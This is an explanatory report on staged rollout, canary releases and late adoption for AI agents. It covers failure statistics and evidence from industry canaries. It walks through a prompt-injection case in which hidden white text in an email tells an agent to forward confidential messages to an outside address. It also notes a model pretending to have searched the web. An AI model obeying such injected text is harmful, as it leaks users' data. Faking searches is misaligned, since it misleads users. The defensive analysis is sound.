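# Staged rollout and deliberate late adoption as risk management for agentic AI

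## What are staged rollout and late adoption, and how could they reduce risk?

Staged rollout means releasing a product, or a new version of one, to successively larger groups, and deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead. Deliberate late adoption means that a person or organisation that could use the product now waits until others have used it for a while. Both rest on the expectation that a small number of early users will run into the product's faults, and that later users will be better off as a result.

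Developers test products before anyone outside uses them, but some defects still get through. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, explains that for ordinary software, a test environment never matches the live service exactly and tests probably don't cover every scenario. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel considers new technologies more generally in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), starting from a dilemma formulated by David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it may be too entrenched to change. Better prediction can't fully solve this problem, because some effects will surprise everyone. Van de Poel instead proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and using that to improve it.

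### AI agents and the cost of their mistakes

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending email or running commands, as well as answering questions. Asked to reschedule a meeting, a chatbot can suggest a new time, while an agent can move the meeting in the calendar and write to everyone invited. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process.

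A person normally reads a chatbot's output, perhaps carelessly, before it has any effect. An agent can act without this check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that an agent's failure can cause harm directly, with no opportunity for a human to intervene.

How much harm an agent can do depends a good deal on what it can access. It needs logins to be useful, and organisations often grant more access than it needs; one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples is an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Those logins let the agent act on accounts and systems that its developer doesn't run, which limits what anyone can repair afterwards. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not reverse what it has already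 done in outside systems. For example, a developer can withdraw a bad version in minutes, but that doesn't recall a message the agent has already sent to the wrong client.

An agent also reads material that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in the material to make the agent act against its user. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to go through recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The user can't see that text, but the agent processes it with the rest of the email. If the attack succeeds, the agent forwards those messages while the user waits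 for the drafts.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces this to a basic weakness in current language models: they do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, which agents have to read to do their work. The same trick works on chatbots, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that a chatbot may produce only misleading text, while an agent with tools can leak data or take irreversible actions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns that theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An email agent has all three by design, and anyone who knows its address can send it text.

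### The vocabulary of release

In a canary release, a developer sends a small share of live traffic to a new version and compares it with the old one. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. Google calls the part of the service that receives the change the "canary" and the rest the "control". If errors rise in both groups at once, the cause is probably something other than the new version.

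A limited beta, which developers also call a pilot or a research preview, is a release to a restricted group of users. These users have usually signed up, whereas people may be part of a canary without knowing it, because a developer can route traffic to one without asking them. General availability is the point at which any eligible customer can use the product. Developers use the labels between limited beta and general availability loosely. For example, Anthropic called its browser agent a research preview, then a beta once every subscriber to one of its plans could use it.

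A gate is the rule and the decision that determine whether a release may widen. *AgentAssay* (2026), which deals with testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, defines one formally. The gate returns "deploy" if the test suite passes and the tests cover at least a set minimum, "block" if the suite fails, and "manual" if the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too thin. The "manual" outcome is useful for agents because the same request may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a handful of runs is often inconclusive. A gate for a live release uses evidence from use as well as from tests, but it needs the same sort of rule. Lonkar adds that a canary must have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. Without these, a staged rollout could keep widening on schedule even when the evidence is bad.

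Rollback, which means returning users to the previous version, is the standard response when a canary release shows problems. It requires an acceptable previous version. An agent's first launch has none, so the developer can only switch the agent off.

### Two people deciding

Staged rollout and late adoption differ in who makes the decision and in what information and powers the decision-maker has. The two are easy to confuse because both mean that some people get the product later.

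A developer who stages a release can see logs and complaints from all the early users and can halt the release for everybody. A user who waits usually sees only what has become public, and can protect only themselves and whoever depends on them. Waiting doesn't slow the release, so people who install the agent on the first day are still exposed to any early problems.

Developers and users can make these decisions independently. A developer may launch to everyone at once, leaving users to decide whether to wait. Even if the developer stages the release carefully, some customers may hold off for another six months after general availability. Organisations can also adopt early but narrowly, running a small staged rollout of their own whatever the developer has done. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that they begin with low-risk tasks and increase an agent's access and autonomy in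 phases.

### Accidents and attacks

An agent in early use can fail by accident or because of an attack. Accidents are unintended failures, such as misreading a request, picking the wrong file, or dropping a step halfway through a long job. Attacks are failures that someone causes deliberately, and prompt injection is the main example. Bengio and colleagues also separate unintended reliability failures from those that malicious actors induce.

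In *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper about why small security protocols so often turn out to be broken, Anderson and Needham compare ordinary engineering to programming Murphy's computer, where whatever can go wrong eventually will. They compare security engineering to programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient possible moment because an opponent, unlike chance, looks for that moment.

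The difference affects how much people can learn from a first stage with few incidents. If an agent causes a certain kind of accident with probability *p* on each task, then *n* tasks produce about *n* × *p* such accidents. As the release grows, *p* stays roughly the same if later users give the agent similar work. Early use is therefore a sample of later use, though a rare accident may appear only in a very large sample.

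For attacks, the corresponding calculation is *a* × *s*, where *a* is the number of attempts and *s* is the share that succeed. The number of attempts depends on whether anyone thinks the early users are worth attacking, so it can be zero during a beta and large a month after general availability, even if the software hasn't changed. A beta without a successful attack could therefore mean either that *s* is low or that nobody tried. Developers can supply attempts by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, but then the evidence comes from the testers, and the staged release contributes little to it.

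Mistakes and attacks can share a cause. An agent with permission to delete any file may delete the wrong one by mistake or because it followed an attacker's instructions. Narrowing that permission helps in both cases, but a month of ordinary use without problems is evidence mainly about the risk of mistakes.

### Five links

For an early release to protect the people who come later, five things have to happen in order:

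1. The failure occurs in the early cohort.
2. Someone notices it.
3. It reaches the person who decides.
4. That person acts before the release widens.
5. The fix works.

Suppose a company builds an email agent called Courier, which reads a user's mail, drafts replies and sends them. The company expects two million users but first releases Courier to 20,000 volunteers. When a user has two contacts with the same first name, a fault sometimes makes Courier pick the wrong one, and it sends a note about a salary to the wrong Maria.

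The first link holds only if some of the volunteers have two contacts named Maria and ask Courier to write to one of them. If most of them signed up with new accounts that have a dozen contacts each, the fault may never appear. Google advises that a canary should be large enough and last long enough to represent the full deployment, and that this takes more traffic when requests are more varied. Requests to an email agent vary widely, so its canary would need a lot of traffic.

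If the fault does occur, Courier's servers will record that the message was sent successfully, so an automatic comparison of error rates between versions would not reveal the problem. Someone has to check the sent folder, or the wrong Maria has to write back to ask about the message. Many agent failures are likely to be like this, with the agent completing the wrong action without an error.

News of the problem then has to reach the person who runs the release. A user complains, and a support worker reasonably assumes that the user chose the wrong contact and closes the ticket. Even if ten workers each close a ticket like this, the person who runs the release still gets no report. The news has further to go to reach people outside the company who are waiting to adopt Courier, because they can't see its support tickets. They depend on a victim posting about the problem, a journalist writing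 about it, or the company disclosing it.

Even if the release manager hears about the fault, they may not want to stop a launch that is set for Thursday and already advertised. Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments with technology include both the possibility of adapting or stopping and the willingness to do so. These are separate requirements, since a manager may have a working off switch and every incentive not to use it. The conditions also include a clear distribution of responsibilities, which matters for both this link and the previous one. If nobody knows whose job it is to stop Courier, there is no clear person to receive the complaint. This link is easier, at least on paper, for the waiting user, who need only hear about the fault before installing Courier and then hold off.

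Finally, the company changes Courier so that it asks the user whenever two contacts share a first name. This may work, but it may also miss nicknames or ask so often that people click through without reading. Lonkar argues that when an agent changes during its canary, each resulting version should count as a new candidate or be justified separately. By that standard, the repaired Courier should go through its own stage, because the evidence so far comes from the earlier version.

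The safeguard works only if every link in the chain holds. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is made up, but a safeguard can be poor even when each of its links looks fairly reliable.

Catching an attack on Courier depends on the same links, and some are weaker. Someone must choose to send a malicious email to one of the 20,000 volunteers, out of all the world's inboxes. The victim sees the drafts they asked for and has no reason to look further. Unlike the bug with the two Marias, an attacker can also adapt to the fix. If the company filters out white text, the attacker can try tiny text or an image.

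### Learning about a failure and limiting its harm

Early release can reveal that a failure exists and limit how many people it harms in the meantime. Van de Poel combines these benefits in a single condition, that those who introduce a technology should scale up consciously "to avoid large-scale harm and to improve learning", but a release can provide one without the other.

A staged rollout limits harm automatically because only some requests reach the new version. In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to everyone would cause 20% of all requests to fail, but releasing it to 5% of traffic causes only 1% to fail. This reduction applies from the start of the release, even before anyone notices the fault.

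A small stage limits harm only while it lasts, though. Suppose Courier's fault misdirects one email a week for one user in a hundred. That makes 200 misdirected emails a week among 20,000 volunteers, and 20,000 a week at full scale. If any of the five links breaks, the company widens the release anyway, and the small stage has only postponed most of the harm. Similarly, a user who waits six months avoids misdirected mail during that time, but still gets the faulty agent if nobody has found the fault by then.

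A company can also learn about a fault without limiting the harm it does. If it launches Courier to two million people on one day and watches closely, it may find the fault within hours, far sooner than with a small beta, but Courier will already have misdirected a great deal of mail. A smaller first stage reduces the harm a fault can do, but also makes the fault less likely to be noticed.

A small cohort also limits the number of users, but not necessarily the damage. With ordinary web software, fewer users usually means less damage, because a failed request mostly hurts the person who made it. An agent's mistake can hurt people who never signed up, like both Marias, and one early user may hold far more sensitive material than the next thousand. If a hospital administrator joins Courier's beta and gives it access to the whole mailbox, a single successful injection could expose the correspondence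 of every patient in it.

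## How large and how long must an early release be to reveal a rare failure?

A smaller first stage is less likely to reveal a fault, and for accidental failures fairly simple arithmetic shows how much less likely. Suppose a company pilots an agent with 1,000 users who each give it 20 tasks a week for four weeks, for a total of 80,000 tasks. The company then plans to offer the agent to 10 million users, who at the same pace would give it 200 million tasks a week.

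### The chance of seeing a failure at all

Let *p* again be the probability of a particular failure on any one task. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every task and that tasks don't affect each other. One task then passes without the failure with probability 1 − *p*, two in a row with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

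1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is small, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of failures. It is 63% when *np* is 1 and 95% when *np* is 3.

| How often the failure happens | Expected failures in the pilot | Chance of at least one | Failures per week after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 80 | over 99.99% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 99.97% | 20,000 |
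| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 55% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 8% | 200 |

The pilot will almost certainly contain a 1-in-10,000 failure but will probably miss a 1-in-a-million failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure at least once, the company would need about 3 million tasks. Reaching that number would take 37,500 users four weeks, or the original 1,000 users almost three years.

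Researchers can observe no failures even when they set the failure rate themselves. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random at chosen rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 test conditions produced a failure in up to 50 trials each. The formula predicts roughly this, since 50 trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000 produce no failures 95% of the time.

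### What a clean pilot rules out

Now suppose the pilot ends without any failures. The company can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the answer comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

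Medical researchers plan safety studies using the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rate of such problems would have been below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence.

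For the agent, the bound is 3/80,000, or about 1 in 27,000. A failure at that rate would happen 7,500 times a week among 10 million users. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a clean pilot can't establish that. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 1 in 17,000.

A clean result is also weak evidence about failures much rarer than 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by comparing how likely a result is under two hypotheses. A clean pilot is 96% as likely if the failure happens once in a million tasks as if it happens once in 2 million, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

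Many agent tests are far smaller than this pilot. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports tests of whether agents do damage on office tasks such as sorting incidents and correcting contract prices, with 8 or 16 runs for many tasks. No damage in 8 runs is compatible with a damage rate of up to 36.9%, and no damage in 16 runs with up to 20.6%. (These are exact intervals, because the rule of three is only a good approximation above about 30 trials.)

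Even the 95% bound is sometimes wrong. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a randomly scheduled workflow never succeeded in 256 runs, although its exact chance of success was 1 in 70. The rule of three would have put the success rate below about 1 in 85. The probability of 256 straight failures was about 2.5%, so a developer who runs enough tests will eventually see a similarly misleading result.

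### Many rare failures together

An agent can fail in hundreds of ways, and even if each is rare, failures overall may not be. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure not seen before.

A classic estimate of the chance that the next task will fail in a new way is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Many one-off failures suggest that other kinds remain unseen. If the pilot turned up a hypothetical 40 kinds of failure that each happened once, the chance would be about 40/80,000, or 1 in 2,000. After launch, that would mean 100,000 tasks a week failing in ways that the pilot never showed. A pilot could easily leave many kinds of failure undiscovered,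 even after every known fault is fixed.

Li and colleagues tested their own method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, after an AI judge had helped to sort the failures into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this chance had dropped below 10%, which isn't a demanding target. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives a trivial failure the same weight as a deleted database.

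### Failures that nobody reports

So far the arithmetic assumes that someone records every failure. If users report only one in ten, the 1-in-10,000 failure still happens about 8 times in the pilot, but the expected number of reports is 0.8. The chance that the company receives even one report falls from 99.97% to 55%. The chance of two or more is only 19%, which matters if support staff tend to put a lone complaint down to user error. (Patients and doctors leave many drug reactions unreported too.)

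The rule of three weakens in the same proportion. If only one failure in ten is reported, a pilot with no reports is compatible with a failure rate of 30/80,000, or about 1 in 2,700. That would be 75,000 failures a week at full scale. The company usually doesn't know the reporting rate, so it can't be sure how much to correct for it. It could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of completed tasks itself, but this takes labour. A cheap AI judge only partly solves this, because it makes mistakes. When Li and colleagues used one, they needed reliable labels for only 896 sessions instead of 3,045, but had to run 8,943 sessions to reach the same certainty.

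People may also need to see several cases before they recognise a pattern. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour after OpenAI released a model. They assumed their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for as many as ten new kinds, they could rule out only misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which assumes a single case is enough, would have given 1 in 233,000. If the company running the pilot also needed ten cases, its chance of recognising the 1-in-10,000 failure would be about 28%.

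### Telling whether a new version is worse

Some failures are common, and the company wants to know whether an update has made them more so. Suppose the old version fails on 1.0% of tasks and the new one on 1.2%. With 1,000 tasks each, the expected counts are 10 and 12, and chance alone often produces a gap of two. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

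Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% takes a little over 40,000 tasks in each group, so the entire pilot, split evenly between the versions, would be just about large enough. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 160,000 tasks in each group. At full scale, a rise of 0.2 percentage points means 400,000 more failures a week.

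This calculation assumes a single test at the end of the pilot. A release manager who sees results daily will want to act sooner, and has good reason to, since each extra day exposes more people to a bad version. But each time someone runs an ordinary test on two identical versions, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. With four weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 13%, and with 28 daily tests to more than a quarter. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix were repeatedly running tests that are valid only when run once.

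Sequential tests keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% however often people look. The simplest approach is to fix the looks in advance and divide the 5% among them, such as 1.25% for each of four weekly looks. More flexible methods allow a look after every task. Li and colleagues describe one that bounds a failure rate instead of comparing two versions, and they explain it with an imaginary gambler. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each task without a failure adds a tiny amount to the gambler's money, and each failure takes away about half of it. These payoffs make the bet fair if the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a losing one if it is higher. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the balance as often as it likes and stop once it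 reaches $20, with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

This flexibility requires more tasks. With no failures, the gambler needs about 60,000 tasks to reach $20, twice as many as under the rule of three, and each failure adds roughly 14,000 more. Bigger bets would reach $20 sooner if there were no early failures, but a single failure would lose the gambler nearly all the money.

Changing the agent during the pilot also reduces the evidence, since by Lonkar's standard the changed version is a new candidate. If the company replaces the agent halfway through the four weeks, the version it launches has handled only 40,000 tasks. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 13,000, or 15,000 failures a week.

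### When 80,000 tasks are worth fewer

The formulas treat the pilot's 80,000 tasks as independent, but only 1,000 people took part. Suppose a fault affects just 1 user in 1,000, perhaps those with an unusual calendar setup, and makes the agent fail on a tenth of their tasks. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. But the pilot can reveal the fault only if it includes at least one such user, which has a 63% chance. If tasks failed independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 99.97%. If nobody in the pilot has the problem, the rule of three applies to the 1,000 users, and as many as 30,000 of the eventual 10 million could be affected.

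One device may start many videos in a video-streaming canary, so *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares devices rather than individual video starts. Similarly, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent trials when reading developers' safety results.

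Requests, like users, differ in risk. If request *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ), and a few dangerous requests may account for most of that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to forecast risk from a small sample. They estimate each request's failure probability, even when a typical answer looks safe, and extrapolate from the highest values. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A company could do something similar by replaying pilot requests in a sandbox. The method assumes that later requests resemble the earlier ones.

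#### Harm that takes time to appear

Adding users to an early release doesn't help if harm takes longer to discover than the release lasts. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such delays in its canary for prediction models by comparing versions only on cases whose outcomes are already known. Suppose people take three weeks to discover a certain mistake, such as a wrong figure in an invoice. By the end of a four-week pilot, the company can know only about mistakes made in the first week, so it effectively has 20,000 tasks instead of 80,000. If discovery takes five weeks, it has no usable tasks, even with a million users.

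Some situations also take time to arise. A pilot in February won't test an agent on year-end accounts, and an agent that stores memories won't yet have a year's worth of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that short tests can miss behaviour that emerges only after several agents have adapted to one another.

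#### Volunteers who differ from later users

People who sign up early may use an agent differently from those who come later. Suppose the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks that involve a shared calendar and never on other tasks. If a tenth of the public's tasks involve shared calendars, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. But if early users mostly work alone and only 0.5% of their tasks involve a shared calendar, a pilot of 80,000 tasks would include 400 relevant ones and have a 33% chance of showing the failure.

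Li and colleagues show how to correct for a difference like this by giving more weight to tasks underrepresented in the test. In this example, each shared-calendar task would count 20 times. The correction works only if the company knows how the public's tasks will differ from the volunteers', which is hard to know before launch. It also can't account for a type of task that never came up in the test.

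Differences in the setting can matter even more than differences in the requests. Williams and colleagues had a new model answer real conversations from an earlier model's users to forecast, before release, how often it would misbehave. Most forecasts were reasonably close, but one behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

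#### Supervision that hides failures

Reid and colleagues note that closer human oversight in pilots can mask problems that emerge when people step back. If a user sees that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder and clicks "no", no harm occurs and the company may record no failure. If pilot users stop nine out of ten mistakes, a 1-in-10,000 failure looks like a 1-in-100,000 failure, and the chance of seeing it falls to 55%. Once users stop checking, the harm becomes ten times as frequent, although the agent is no worse.

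People seem to check less over time. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave it more autonomy. Developers can also change the default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where a classifier checks the agent's actions. Evidence from users who approved each step would be a poor guide to these sessions. A company can recover some of the evidence that users' checks hide by counting every action a user blocks or reverses as a failure, and by letting some pilot users work with the amount of supervision it expects after launch.

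### Why attacks have no fixed *p*

All these calculations assume that *p* stays roughly the same, but attackers can change it. An attacker might spend a month testing hidden instructions on their own copy of an agent, find wording that works, and send it to a million inboxes the next morning. The chance of a successful attack on a given task could rise overnight from practically zero to quite high, even if the agent hasn't changed.

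No amount of clean data can rule out such a jump. Li and colleagues call the statistical problem "hopeless" when the failure probability can change arbitrarily between trials, because past trials then provide no information about the next one. Their method works because the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as the list of known ones grows. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. The pilot's 80,000 tasks without a successful attack bound only how often attacks succeeded under the conditions of those four weeks. If nobody attacked the 1,000 users, the rule of three gives no bound on how often an attempt would succeed.

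Red-teaming can fill this gap, but its results depend heavily on the testers. Kaur stresses that a measured harm rate depends on the attack method and the scoring rule as well as the model. The skill of the attack can matter far more than the number of attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. Suppose a fixed set of prompts causes harm once in 1,000 tries on the weak system and once in 2,000 on the sound one. It would take about 4,400 clean results from those prompts to give as much evidence of soundness as one failed attempt by the red team. But if the team would break both systems 90% of the time, a failed attempt would not help tell them apart.

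## What have canary releases caught and missed in ordinary software and AI services?

Most of the evidence on staged rollout comes from ordinary software, where the danger is usually an accident rather than an attacker. Large internet companies put thousands of changes through canary releases, and some have published how they do it and what happened when a bad change got through.

### How a canary release works

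Suppose the company behind Courier, the imaginary email agent, wants to replace version 1, which is in general use, with version 2. It starts by giving version 2, the canary, to a small share of users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber in which a new feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users over five one-day stages. Each user should stay on one version. Google points out that otherwise the canary's reply to one request can change the next request, which may go to the old version and make it misbehave.

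The company then needs a baseline, and the best one is a group that uses version 1 at the same time. In Uber's example, this control group is as large as the canary until the last stage. Comparing this week's figures with last week's is simpler but riskier, because people may use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend. The company must also keep separate figures for each version, because a small canary's errors can look like ordinary noise in the figures for the whole service.

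Choosing what to measure is harder. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the health checks that every code or configuration change must pass as it rolls out to Meta's live services. Each check has a measurement, a rule for passing and a list of the stages where it applies. The rule can be a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%, or a comparison with the control group, which is less affected by daily swings in traffic. Service owners can skip a check in the smallest stages, where there is too little data to mean much. Every service starts with default checks on measures such as crashes, errors and memory use, and most owners never change them. Defaults like these would catch a version of Courier that crashes but miss one that sends a salary note to the wrong Maria.

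Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily help. Google suggests a dozen at most, because badly chosen metrics add false alarms, and operators who see too many false alarms start to ignore the canary.

Choosing how long to watch a canary release means balancing speed against coverage. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automated system at Google that needs at least five minutes of data to evaluate a release. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Most catastrophic failures there appear within an hour of an update, but one fault took more than 32 hours to show. The system therefore combines a fast analysis of the hour before and after each update with a slower one covering 30 days. Anyone who checks the figures repeatedly also needs a sequential test to limit false alarms.

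A person or a program then has to decide whether the canary passes. Google's judge returns only "pass" or "fail", with no confidence score, so that the rollout software doesn't have to interpret the result. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* presents an open-source tool that fetches the chosen metrics, runs statistical tests on them and combines the results into one score. Spinnaker is delivery software that works with Kayenta, and its guide *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a "marginal" threshold of 75. A canary that scores below 75 stops at once.

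If the canary fails, most of Meta's pipelines roll back automatically, while some pause and call the engineer on duty. A rollback usually resolves the problem for a web server, but not for an agent that has already sent emails.

### How often canaries catch faults

There is no good estimate of the share of faulty releases that canaries catch. To calculate one, a company would have to count the faulty releases that canaries missed, including any whose faults nobody ever found. To know how much harm the canaries prevented, it would also need some idea of what would have happened without them.

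Google's developers struggled to measure how much harm their canary system prevents. Davidovič and Beyer write that the team considered letting through some releases that had failed the canary check and measuring the damage, but so many things affect the size of an outage that they didn't expect a clear answer. Instead, the team read reports on large outages and looked for ones that the system could have prevented but hadn't. Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them. The comparison is suggestive, but those groups may differ in other ways too.

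Over eight months of use in 2018, Microsoft's Gandalf system caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Li and colleagues at Microsoft report 100% recall for these updates, which normally means that a system missed nothing. But they define it as no bad update causing a high-impact outage, so a fault that slipped through and caused minor trouble wouldn't count. They also report that 99.2% of the updates Gandalf flagged as suspicious were stopped before reaching production, but this figure doesn't measure how many bad updates it missed.

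The paper reports that Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional deployments for the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 known faults, or 95%. (The paper puts recall at 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all deployments in which Gandalf didn't miss a fault.) It missed one fault because logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component produced a generic timeout message instead of a specific error. The true catch rate is probably lower than 95%, since the count includes only faults that people eventually found.

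Zhao and colleagues created their own faults to avoid the problem of unknown ones. They took a yes-or-no measure of user sessions that was normally "yes" about 70% of the time, and shifted it by an average of 5% (for example, to about 73.5%) in the group with the new feature. They ran 200 trials for each rollout schedule, on both real and synthetic data. The sequential test detected the shift in 97% to 99% of trials, and raised a false alarm in 1% to 4% of trials where nothing had changed.

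Detection took 44 to 63 hours on average, depending on the schedule and the data. On real data, the slowest schedule took 58 hours, by which time the feature had typically passed through the 1% and 5% stages and reached 20% of users. The test monitored the same measure that the researchers had altered. The results are therefore good evidence that a canary can detect a moderate change in something it measures, but a real fault may affect something it doesn't measure.

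Other companies provide less evidence. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley cite an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Some of the remaining incidents presumably have nothing to do with releases. KL and colleagues say that Meta's checks prevent a significant number of incidents a year, but don't say how many. They report that Meta cut false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. That reduction matters because engineers stop investigating alarms that are usually wrong. But it doesn't show that the checks catch bad releases, since a company can also get rid of false alarms by loosening a check until it never fires.

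These companies are unusually well equipped. For *We're Doing It Live*, Schermann, Cito and colleagues interviewed 31 developers and release engineers and collected 187 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 63% used no canary releases or similar methods to find faults. Interviewees who did use them mostly judged a release's health by intuition, for instance by whether a graph looked unusual. Asked how they usually found problems, 85% of survey respondents named customer feedback and 76% named monitoring. The survey dates from before 2018, so practice may have changed. For example, Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens, a food-delivery kitchen company, now go through a canary. They expect canaries to matter more as AI writes more code.

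Evidence on canaries for AI components is thinner and more mixed. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded a simulated robot's skills over six rounds. Their process included a shadow deployment, in which a new version runs alongside the old one without controlling the robot. This revealed 40% of upgrade regressions (changes for the worse) that sandbox tests alone missed. When a skill started to go wrong after activation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases.

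A canary can also do more harm than good. Sadeghian and colleagues tested prediction models that need retraining as the world changes, and scored each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the retraining penalty was low, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams, probably because the canary delayed replacing outdated models with better ones. However, the score counts all wrong predictions equally, and the case for a canary is strongest when a few errors would be disastrous.

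### Bad releases that a canary stopped

In one case, Microsoft was updating the service that handles customers' requests to create and change virtual machines when failures appeared in a different component. Gandalf stopped the update in the canary regions. The team behind the update was sure from experience that it had nothing to do with the failures, so the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again for the same reason in the next stage, the pilot regions. The team then looked more closely and found that its update was at fault. By the time customers in the pilot regions complained, Microsoft had already deployed a fix.

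The second stage was useful here because the same failures appeared in a new place, so coincidence was unlikely. Davidovič and Beyer mention incidents at Google in which users overrode a failed canary and released a broken version. Google's judge also learns what is normal from past releases, so a dangerous release can eventually pass if someone keeps retrying it.

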